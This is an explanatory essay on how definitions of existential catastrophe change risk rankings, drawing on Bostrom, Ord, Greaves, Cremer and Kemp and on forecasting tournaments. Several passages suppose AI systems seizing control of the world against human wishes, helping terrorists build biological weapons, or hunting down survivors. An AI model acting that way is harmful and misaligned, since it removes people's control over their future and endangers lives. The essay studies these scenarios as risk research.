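# How extinction-only, collapse-based and potential-based definitions change the ranking of catastrophic risks

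## What each definition counts as a catastrophe

Global catastrophic risks are risks of events that would seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these events could also end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and researchers call the risks of that existential risks. Researchers rank the risks by estimating how likely each source of harm, or hazard, is to lead to some final outcome, or endpoint, so the ranking depends on which endpoints they count. Extinction-only definitions count only the end of humanity. Collapse-based definitions also count the collapse of civilisation. Potential-based definitions count any permanent loss of most of the value that humanity's future could have had, whether or not people survive.

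Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity. About four billion people are still alive, so the war does not count as a catastrophe on an extinction-only definition. It counts on a collapse-based definition if civilisation breaks down among the survivors, and on a potential-based one if their descendants never rebuild it. Now suppose AI systems take control of the world against human wishes and kill nobody. Civilisation may carry on, with farms, hospitals and power stations running as before. If it does, but people have permanently lost any say over their future, the takeover counts only on a potential-based definition. On the best-known potential-based definition, a comfortable, peaceful world whose technology never advances again belongs in the same class as extinction, even if most of its inhabitants see nothing wrong with it.

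### Extinction

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) begin with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like its clarity, and they advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction risk. But it is unclear who would count as our "descendants".

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers the definition "the extinction of the human species" and rejects it for two reasons. First, humanity will go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down. If people lasted as long as physics allowed, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, so the definition has to concern premature extinction. Second, the boundary of a species has no moral importance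 in itself. *Homo sapiens* might evolve into what biologists would class as a new species, or give way to enhanced "posthumans" or to AI. From an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel) that made humans special.

Greaves also takes geography out of the definition. If the Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled equally good homes on other planets, that would not be a catastrophe of this kind. The survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. She concludes that the best definition that refers only to extinction is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

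The extinction-only definition thus has a species version and a successor version. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, gives an awkward case for each. In the "good extinction", natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. Under the species version this is a catastrophe, because *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, though most people would see an improvement. In the "bad extinction", engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent, exterminate humanity, then colonise the cosmos and live happily. Under the successor version this is not a catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has flourished, even though the copies killed every human being. Torres proposes to count the loss of the present population or of any future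 population "that we care about". This gives the expected verdict in both cases, but only by making the definition of extinction depend on what people value.

### Collapse

Both the broad and narrow versions of a collapse-based definition include extinction. The broad version also includes any global collapse of civilisation, even if people rebuild within a few centuries. The narrow version adds only unrecovered collapse, in which people survive but advanced civilisation never returns.

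The case for the narrow version goes back to *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense. Bostrom separated "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones. A world war fought with conventional weapons is endurable, and so is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Bostrom calls both extremely horrible, but he does not count them as existential risks because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, a collapse followed by recovery is not an existential catastrophe.

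The broad version is closer to the idea of a global catastrophe, which researchers usually define by a death toll. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) mentions the loss of 10% of human lives as a typical threshold. A pandemic could pass that threshold while governments, trade and industry kept working, so a global catastrophe is not always a collapse.

Writers also disagree about how far civilisation has to fall to count as collapsed. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord is concerned in *The Precipice* (2020) with a permanent return to life without agriculture. Greaves describes a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced technological civilisation never re-emerging. A world of peasant farmers that never reindustrialised would fit her description but not the first. Two forecasters can therefore agree about what is likely to happen and still give different probabilities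 for "unrecovered collapse".

### Lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four classes:

- Bangs are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently prevent them from developing into "posthumans". An unrecovered collapse is a crunch, and so is a static world government that stops technological progress.
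- Shrieks are futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for example under a repressive global regime.
- Whimpers are gradual. A posthuman civilisation evolves until the things people value have disappeared or nearly so.

Under the successor version of an extinction-only definition, the only catastrophes would be bangs and any whimper that ends in the death of all intelligent life.

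In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord report. An existential risk now had to threaten either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. He tied this potential to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. In Cremer and Kemp's summary, humanity can die out before reaching maturity, or fail to reach it because of an unrecovered collapse, repeated collapses or a plateau. It can also reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and later be ruined.

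Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", where "humanity" includes our successors as well as *Homo sapiens*. He says it can take three forms: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. The destruction need not be total. In a passage that the research organisation Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires an existential catastrophe to remove most of humanity's potential and leave very little of it.

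Cotton-Barratt and Ord had found a difficulty with the word "permanent" five years earlier. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the definition omits a kind of event that people want to avoid for the same reasons as the events it includes. But if it is one, and humanity does escape, then the loss was not permanent. They therefore count any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. The regime destroys most of this expected value on the day it takes power. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, and if humanity escapes, that is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which expected value is much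 higher than before.

Greaves reaches a similar position. She argues that, of the meanings of "potential" she considers, only expected value works, and she would rather use that term openly. If potential meant the value of the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would not reduce it, since hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. If it meant how well things would be expected to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action, it would leave out the scenarios that cause concern. People fear a permanent dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to act for the best once it is in place.

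### The loss threshold

On Greaves's preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She measures the fraction against immediate, painless extinction. Let N be the expected value of the future on present evidence, C the expected value if the event in question happens, and X the expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Setting aside the requirement of permanence, the event is an existential catastrophe when

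N − C > α × (N − X)

The loss threshold α is the share of the future's expected value that must be lost before an event counts as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% and says 50% would also be reasonable. She regards this vagueness as harmless because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way.

The choice of α affects which events count as catastrophes. In a simplified example, extinction has a value of 0, the present expected value is 100, and a collapse loses all of that value if civilisation never recovers and none if it does. A collapse with a 30% chance of recovery then leaves an expected value of 30. This 70% loss is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. A collapse with a 60% chance of recovery loses 40% and is not a catastrophe at either threshold. Greaves's dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow loses about 99% on the same assumptions and is a catastrophe at both.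 The formula also allows losses above 100%, for futures worse than extinction.

The phrase "if the event happens" can be read in two ways. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. Years later the public finds out. A rational person who heard the news would drastically lower their estimate of the future's value, so a definition based on updating probabilities on the event would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what the event would cause. The discovery causes no loss of value, because the takeover had already done the damage.

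She requires permanence to exclude another invented case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, tortures them all, and dies. The world then returns to normal, but the loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction. She notes that real concerns are not like this, so a definition can exclude the case to focus on those that do worry people.

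### Eight outcomes compared

The table applies the definitions to eight outcomes. The two collapse-based columns use the successor version of extinction.

| Outcome | Extinction-only (species) | Extinction-only (successor) | Collapse-based (broad) | Collapse-based (narrow) | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement by successors whose lives have value | Yes | No | No | No | No |
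| Replacement by successors without value | Yes | If they cannot feel | If they cannot feel | If they cannot feel | Yes |
| Unrecovered collapse | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse with recovery | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent dictatorship | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Permanent stagnation at a decent standard of living | No | No | No | No | Depends on the future forgone |
| Value erosion | No | No | No | No | If most of the value goes |

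Only some of the definitions in the table contain the one before them, so moving from extinction to collapse to potential does not always raise the probability of catastrophe. Everything that counts as a catastrophe under the successor version of extinction also counts under the narrow collapse-based definition. Everything in the narrow collapse column also counts under a potential-based definition, provided that extinction and unrecovered collapse destroy most of the future's value.

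Two rows don't fit the pattern. Replacement by valuable successors is a catastrophe only for someone who thinks the species itself is what matters, so the species version counts it but potential-based definitions don't. A collapse with recovery counts only on the broad collapse-based definition. Switching from that definition to a potential-based one therefore removes some outcomes and adds others, so it can raise or lower the estimated risk from a given hazard.

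If successors "without value" are machines that feel nothing, no sentient life remains, and the outcome is a catastrophe under the successor version. If they can feel but lead wretched lives, intelligent and sentient life has survived, and the outcome is a catastrophe only under the species version and potential-based definitions. Greaves mentions that machines without feelings might also create large numbers of other beings with good lives, which would give the outcome value. The table's "No" for a recovered collapse is a judgement made in hindsight. On an expected-value definition, a collapse with very poor odds of recovery was an existential catastrophe when it happened, even if civilisation later recovered.

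Stagnation is the least settled case, even among people who accept a potential-based definition. Bostrom counts a permanent plateau as a catastrophe, and Ord does too if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. On an expected-value definition, the answer depends on what people could have expected otherwise. Someone who already thought a plateau very likely would have a low value of N, and its arrival would take away little of that value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's wording instead compares the outcome with the most optimistic future humanity could reach.

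### Calculating the risk from a hazard

Once the endpoints are fixed, the same formula gives the risk from any hazard under any definition:

risk = P(hazard) × P(counted endpoint | hazard)

The first factor is the probability that the hazard occurs within some period, such as this century. The second is the probability that the hazard, if it occurs, leads to an endpoint that the definition counts as a catastrophe. Changing the definition changes only the second factor.

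The choice of definition can change how two hazards rank even when their probabilities stay the same, as an invented example shows. Hazard A has a 10% chance of occurring. If it does, the chance of extinction is 1%, of unrecovered collapse 4%, and of collapse with recovery 40%. Hazard B has a 2% chance of occurring. If it does, the chance of extinction is 10% and of a permanent dictatorship 50%. On an extinction-only definition, A carries a risk of 0.1% and B a risk of 0.2%, so B ranks first. On the broad collapse-based definition, A's risk is 4.5% and B's is still 0.2%, so A ranks first. On a potential-based definition, A's risk is 0.5% and B's is 1.2%, so B ranks first again.

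The definition can also change which event counts as the catastrophe. In another of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples, an inescapable totalitarian regime rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. The catastrophe is the eruption on an extinction-only definition, but the regime's arrival thousands of years earlier on a potential-based one. Similarly, Convergence Analysis notes that Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change over the next hundred years is the chance that humanity passes a point of no return in that time, even if the final disaster comes much later.

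Cremer and Kemp distrust calculations that take one hazard at a time, because hazards interact with one another and with the weaknesses of the societies they strike. They would instead ask how much an event raises the overall likelihood of extinction. The formula can account for some of these interactions, since its second factor has to cover indirect routes to extinction as well as direct ones. It is less suited to what researchers call risk factors, which are conditions such as international mistrust that may make several hazards more likely at once without being hazards themselves.

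### The dispute over built-in values

Cremer and Kemp have a more basic objection to any potential-based definition. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the whole field to the values of one group, which follows a "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines transhumanism, the view that posthuman ways of living are worth reaching; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future. They point out that on Bostrom's definition a nuclear war that kills everyone soon and a billion years of sustainable, equal human life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes, and they doubt that many people would accept the comparison. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified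 with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they worry about relying on it exclusively when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the later definitions, which refer to "potential" or "expected value" without spelling them out, still depend on particular values when people apply them. In their view, *The Precipice* does not explain why a permanent future without agriculture must be a disaster for people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and work out what its potential is afterwards, in a "Long Reflection", but they object that nobody can tell whether that potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. They also complain that no one has specified how severe a loss must be, or how certain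 to be permanent, to count as a catastrophe. Greaves's α partly answers the question of severity by expressing it as a number that people can argue about, but it does not help anyone decide what to include in the value that α is a share of.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to divide the subject into four fields. "Extinction ethics" would ask whether and why human extinction is bad, and "existential ethics" would compare different forms of society, including possible dystopias. The study of catastrophic risks and the study of extinction risks would deal with causes and probabilities, and could proceed without settling the ethical questions. Cremer and Kemp expect wide agreement that extinction is worth avoiding and much less agreement about everything else. They also see harm in the present confusion, since journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential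 catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

Greaves wants to keep the wider concept because the technologies that might cause extinction might also cause other outcomes that are about as bad, and people who study these technologies need a word that covers both. She adds that the concept is useful even to those who doubt that extinction would be so terrible. Some theories of population ethics give little weight to people who will never exist, and some writers think that animals would be better off without us. People who hold these views may still regard a permanent technological tyranny as a grave catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that they would need a different definition from hers, which uses extinction as the benchmark for badness.

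Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her in correspondence that a purely factual definition would be better, but she sees no clear advantage in either kind. People with different values could use a factual definition to agree on which events were existential catastrophes, but they would disagree about how bad those events were. If they used an evaluative definition, they would agree about how bad existential catastrophes were but not about which events counted. For scientific settings, she proposes keeping the evaluative concept and using it to choose particular events, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, for separate and more factual study. In practice this is close to the division of labour that Cremer and Kemp want. This approach works best for extinction and collapse, because a forecaster can estimate their probability without first agreeing with anyone about what a good life is.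 It is harder to apply to value erosion, because nobody can say whether that has happened without saying which values were worth keeping.

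## How one set of forecasts gives two rankings

Real hazards can switch ranks, as the invented hazards A and B did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) how likely several hazards were to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and how likely each was to leave almost nobody alive. Among the skilled generalist forecasters who took part, the median estimate was highest for nuclear weapons on the first question and for AI on the second.

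### How the tournament worked

Between June and October 2022, 89 "superforecasters" and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The experts worked on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her own table lists answers from 88 superforecasters.

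Participants went through four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then debated them online, superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, and the combined group debated again and resubmitted forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's published medians come from the final stage, except for the questions about pathogens, which it asked separately. Participants could win money for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but the institute found that few people changed their minds.

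Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, and if humanity went extinct, no forecaster would be alive to be rewarded. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions came to the others' answers, the higher the participant scored. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody yet knows whether the link holds over decades.

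The institute counted a hazard as a catastrophe if it caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, which today would mean about 800 million people. It counted a hazard as causing extinction if it wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet even the threshold for a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but they did so over decades.

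The lower threshold is the usual one for a global catastrophe, so it is only a rough substitute for the broad collapse-based definition. The higher threshold is close to the species version of an extinction-only definition. Neither covers a permanent dictatorship or permanent stagnation in which most people survive, so these forecasts cannot be used for a potential-based ranking.

### The superforecasters' two rankings

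The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. "Other natural disasters" are events such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

| Hazard | More than 10% dead within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
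| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The extinction ratio is the probability of extinction from a hazard divided by the probability of a global catastrophe from it. A fall from eight billion people to under 5,000 by 2100 would almost certainly include a five-year period in which more than a tenth of the population died. The ratio therefore roughly estimates how often a catastrophe from that hazard would end in extinction.

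On these figures, nuclear weapons are nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. Natural pathogens fall from third place in the catastrophe ranking to last in the extinction ranking. They are 20 times as likely as other natural disasters to kill a tenth of humanity, but less than half as likely to cause extinction. Engineered pathogens are slightly less likely than natural ones to cause a catastrophe, but more than five times as likely to cause extinction.

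AI's ratio is 18%, but with a 2.13% chance of catastrophe, it would overtake nuclear weapons and rank first on extinction at any ratio above about 3.5%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters rated AI so high because it could hunt down survivors. But a ratio of 18% implies that most AI catastrophes would leave people alive, and Astral Codex Ten offers three ways this could happen. Humans might fight the AI and win. An AI with no plan to kill everyone might still cause a disaster, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Or AI might defeat humanity but let people go on living in some form. This last outcome could still be a catastrophe on a potential-based definition.

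The ranking also depends on the length of the forecast. For the period to 2030, the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause both catastrophe (0.5% against 0.01%) and extinction (0.001% against 0.0001%). For the period to 2050, they considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.03% against 0.01%), but still less likely to cause catastrophe (0.73% against 1.83%). Someone who cares only about extinction would therefore start with nuclear weapons if planning for the next few years, and with AI if planning for the century.

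The five named hazards add up to about 8% for catastrophe, close to the 9.05% for all causes. For extinction they add up to only 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. This gap does not prove that forecasters had some unnamed danger in mind, because the institute asked about the total separately and medians need not add up. But if forecasters did have one in mind, it could be a larger extinction risk than any hazard in the table, possibly even AI.

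### Where the experts disagreed

Experts gave higher estimates for most of the hazards. The next table shows the medians for 2100 from people who specialised in each one.

| Hazard | Experts answering | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 (29 on extinction) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 | 3% | 1% | 33% |
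| Natural pathogens | 7 | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

Here AI ranks first on both thresholds, while second place goes to nuclear weapons on catastrophe and to engineered pathogens on extinction. But this ranking compares the views of different people, since each group of experts judged its own subject, and only seven biological-risk experts answered. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that all the experts in the tournament, counted as one group, put biological risks below both AI and nuclear weapons on both thresholds. Engineered pathogens may therefore rank second on extinction as much because of who answered as because of the risk they pose.

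The ratios of extinction to catastrophe probabilities help show where experts and superforecasters disagree. On AI, the experts' probability of catastrophe is almost six times the superforecasters', but the ratios are fairly close, at 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all. On nuclear weapons, the experts' probability is twice as high for catastrophe and seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the groups may have differed less about the chance of a nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

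The experts and superforecasters disagree most about engineered pathogens. The experts' probability of a catastrophe was about four times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was 100 times as high. About one such catastrophe in 80 would end humanity if the superforecasters are right, and one in three if the experts are. A better estimate of how often engineered outbreaks will occur would do little to settle which share is correct.

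Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The institute recruited some through organisations that work on existential risk. Readers of its announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

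### Limits of the ratios

A ratio of two medians is not a conditional probability, because the forecaster in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.1% respectively. The medians are 4% and 0.1%, so their ratio is 2.5%. But the individual ratios are 90%, 0.25% and 1%, with a median of 1% and an average of about 30%. The ratios in the tables show the general pattern, but small differences between them mean little.

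The pathogen figures need extra care because participants gave them in short surveys before and after the tournament, without debating the questions or writing down their reasons. The institute feared that open discussion of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens might produce ideas useful to someone planning an attack. Williams reports that the superforecasters' extinction estimates for both natural and engineered pathogens were about ten times lower in the second survey than in the first. Her post and the tables above use the second. Estimates ten times higher would put engineered pathogens at around 0.1%, above nuclear weapons, and move natural pathogens off the bottom of the extinction ranking. The forecasts would still give natural pathogens a much higher probability of catastrophe than of extinction, but their exact place in the ranking is much less certain.

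The AI ratio also changes with the choice of forecasters. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict other forecasters' answers. The 16 superforecasters in that fifth put AI at 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 5%. The five AI experts gave 3% and 0.24%, a ratio of 8%. High scorers may be better forecasters, but the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast risks to 2100.

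Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a parallel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as "one in a million", than when they answered in percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement put the difference at a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but a figure such as 0.0018% could still be far off. If the wording affected every hazard equally, the ranking by extinction risk would stay the same, but the ratios would change.

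### After ChatGPT

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of its shorter-term questions now have answers, and AI progressed faster than most participants expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. AI also beat expectations on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four measures, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

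The evidence does not establish that the experts' higher estimates of AI risk are the better ones. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

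The participants' own answers give a better idea of how faster progress might affect the ranking. After the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' answers therefore give anyone who now expects AGI well before 2070 a reason to rank AI further ahead of nuclear weapons as an extinction risk.

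The order on catastrophe could also change, because nuclear weapons' lead over AI is narrow enough for an ordinary revision to remove it. If the nuclear figure stayed at 4%, the AI figure would have to rise from 2.13% to just over 4% for AI to lead on both thresholds. Between mid-2022 and mid-2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus raised their estimate for an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. Astral Codex Ten calculated that the same proportional rise would take the superforecasters to about 5%. There is little sign that they would have accepted this, since most of the participants the institute contacted again in May 2023 kept their old forecasts. Natural pathogens' fall between the two rankings does not depend on any view about AI.

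Later work has done little to narrow the range of opinion on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to find short-term questions that might change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These figures are for existential catastrophe, so they do not replace the tournament's figures for extinction.

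The institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel forecast the chance of an event that kills more than 10% of people, both from any cause and as a direct result of AI. Those forecasts can update the catastrophe column but not the extinction column. The panel also forecast whether any of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism, which is closer to the concerns behind potential-based definitions.

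### The 2008 survey

The ranking had changed in much the same way 14 years earlier, in an informal poll at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). Participants gave their best guess of the chance that each hazard would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The table gives the median guesses, and its last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of at least a billion deaths.

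| Hazard | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ a billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
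| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight hazards for a million deaths, joint fifth for a billion, and joint first for extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second to joint fifth to seventh. A billion people were about 15% of the world's population in 2008, so that threshold is fairly close to the tournament's 10%, although the deaths did not have to occur within five years. In these estimates, nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, almost the same reversal as among the superforecasters.

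Engineered pandemics are the main exception. In 2008 they were rated as likely as nuclear war to reach the two lower thresholds and twice as likely to cause extinction. The tournament's superforecasters rated nuclear weapons as the greater risk at both of the tournament's thresholds, and as about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. The biological-risk experts' extinction estimate is closer to the 2008 estimate.

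The medians for AI are the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, as if any AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The superforecasters' ratio of 18% implies a much higher chance that some people would survive. Part of the difference may come from the respondents, who were attending a 2008 conference on the subject. They put the overall risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, against 6% for the tournament's experts and 1% for its superforecasters. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and the categories overlap, since the one for all wars includes nuclear wars.

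Respondents could also add their own hazards, and several suggested a totalitarian world government. The survey measured every hazard by how many people it killed, so a regime that ruled forever without mass killing would have ranked last in every column.

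## Why it is hard to kill the last survivors

A war or a pandemic could kill billions of people without coming close to causing extinction. About eight billion people are alive today, and the tournament's threshold for extinction was fewer than 5,000 survivors, so a hazard would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to meet it. If a disaster killed 99%, about 80 million people would remain, roughly the population of Germany. Even six disasters in a row, each killing 90% of the people then alive, would leave 8,000. Extinction-only rankings therefore depend mainly on which hazards could keep killing people when the survivors are few and far apart.

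### What protects people, and what a hazard has to overcome

People live on six continents and thousands of islands, in climates from the Arctic to the Sahara, and few disasters would affect them all equally. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, gives the example of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Climate models suggest that smoke from the fires would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5–10°C, so farming might still be possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand.

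Stored food would last longer if fewer people survived. Rodriguez estimates that leftover goods would support billions of people for several months to a year, but hundreds of millions for perhaps a decade or more. There would be enough of even the scarcest supplies to last 800,000 people 50 years, but they would spoil long before anyone used them up.

Survivors would also need skills that many people lack. The Franklin expedition's 100-plus explorers died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming, and that most other survivors would have tools, survival manuals and some time to learn. Infections are also slow to reach remote communities that already feed themselves.

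In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored 20 island states on their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, with New Zealand close behind and Iceland third. They later looked for islands that could still feed themselves if smoke or dust blocked the sun, and found that these three, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were among the most resilient. They also found that New Zealand's society might break down without imported fuel and manufactured parts. Such a breakdown would matter a great deal on a collapse-based definition but much less on an extinction-only one, because farmers in a collapsed country would still be survivors.

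To kill everyone, a hazard would have to reach the islands, shelters and remote valleys and kill nearly everyone there. It would also have to outlast the food stores, or strike before people could take cover. An asteroid impact could darken the sky worldwide, but Rodriguez expects the extreme cooling to pass within ten years. A human-borne pathogen stops spreading when the remaining groups keep away from one another. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, an intelligent agent that wanted everyone dead could search for survivors and try again.

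### A worked example with 100 refuges

Scattered survivors are hard to eliminate because humanity goes extinct only if every group dies out. Suppose a disaster leaves 100 isolated groups of people, each with only a 5% chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Now add a 2% chance that the hazard reaches every group and kills everyone. If n is the number of groups, s is each group's chance of survival otherwise, and c is the chance of this common cause, then

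P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − s)ⁿ

The probability of extinction rises to about 2.6%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the common cause. Doubling the number of groups to 200 would reduce the total only to about 2%, while halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to about 1.6%. Once there are many refuges, adding more does little against a hazard that can reach them all.

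The groups could also share an unknown weakness. Suppose there is no common killer, but the new climate has a 50% chance of making farming impossible everywhere. If farming is possible, each group has a 10% chance of survival, and if it isn't, no group survives. Each group's average chance of survival is still 5%, but the probability of extinction is now about 50%. An estimate of extinction risk that treats the groups as independent can therefore be far too low, even if it uses the correct survival chance for each group.

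### How few people are enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that can sustain itself. Rodriguez, who is concerned mainly with genetic diversity, puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. A summary of her interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, gives a figure of 300. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

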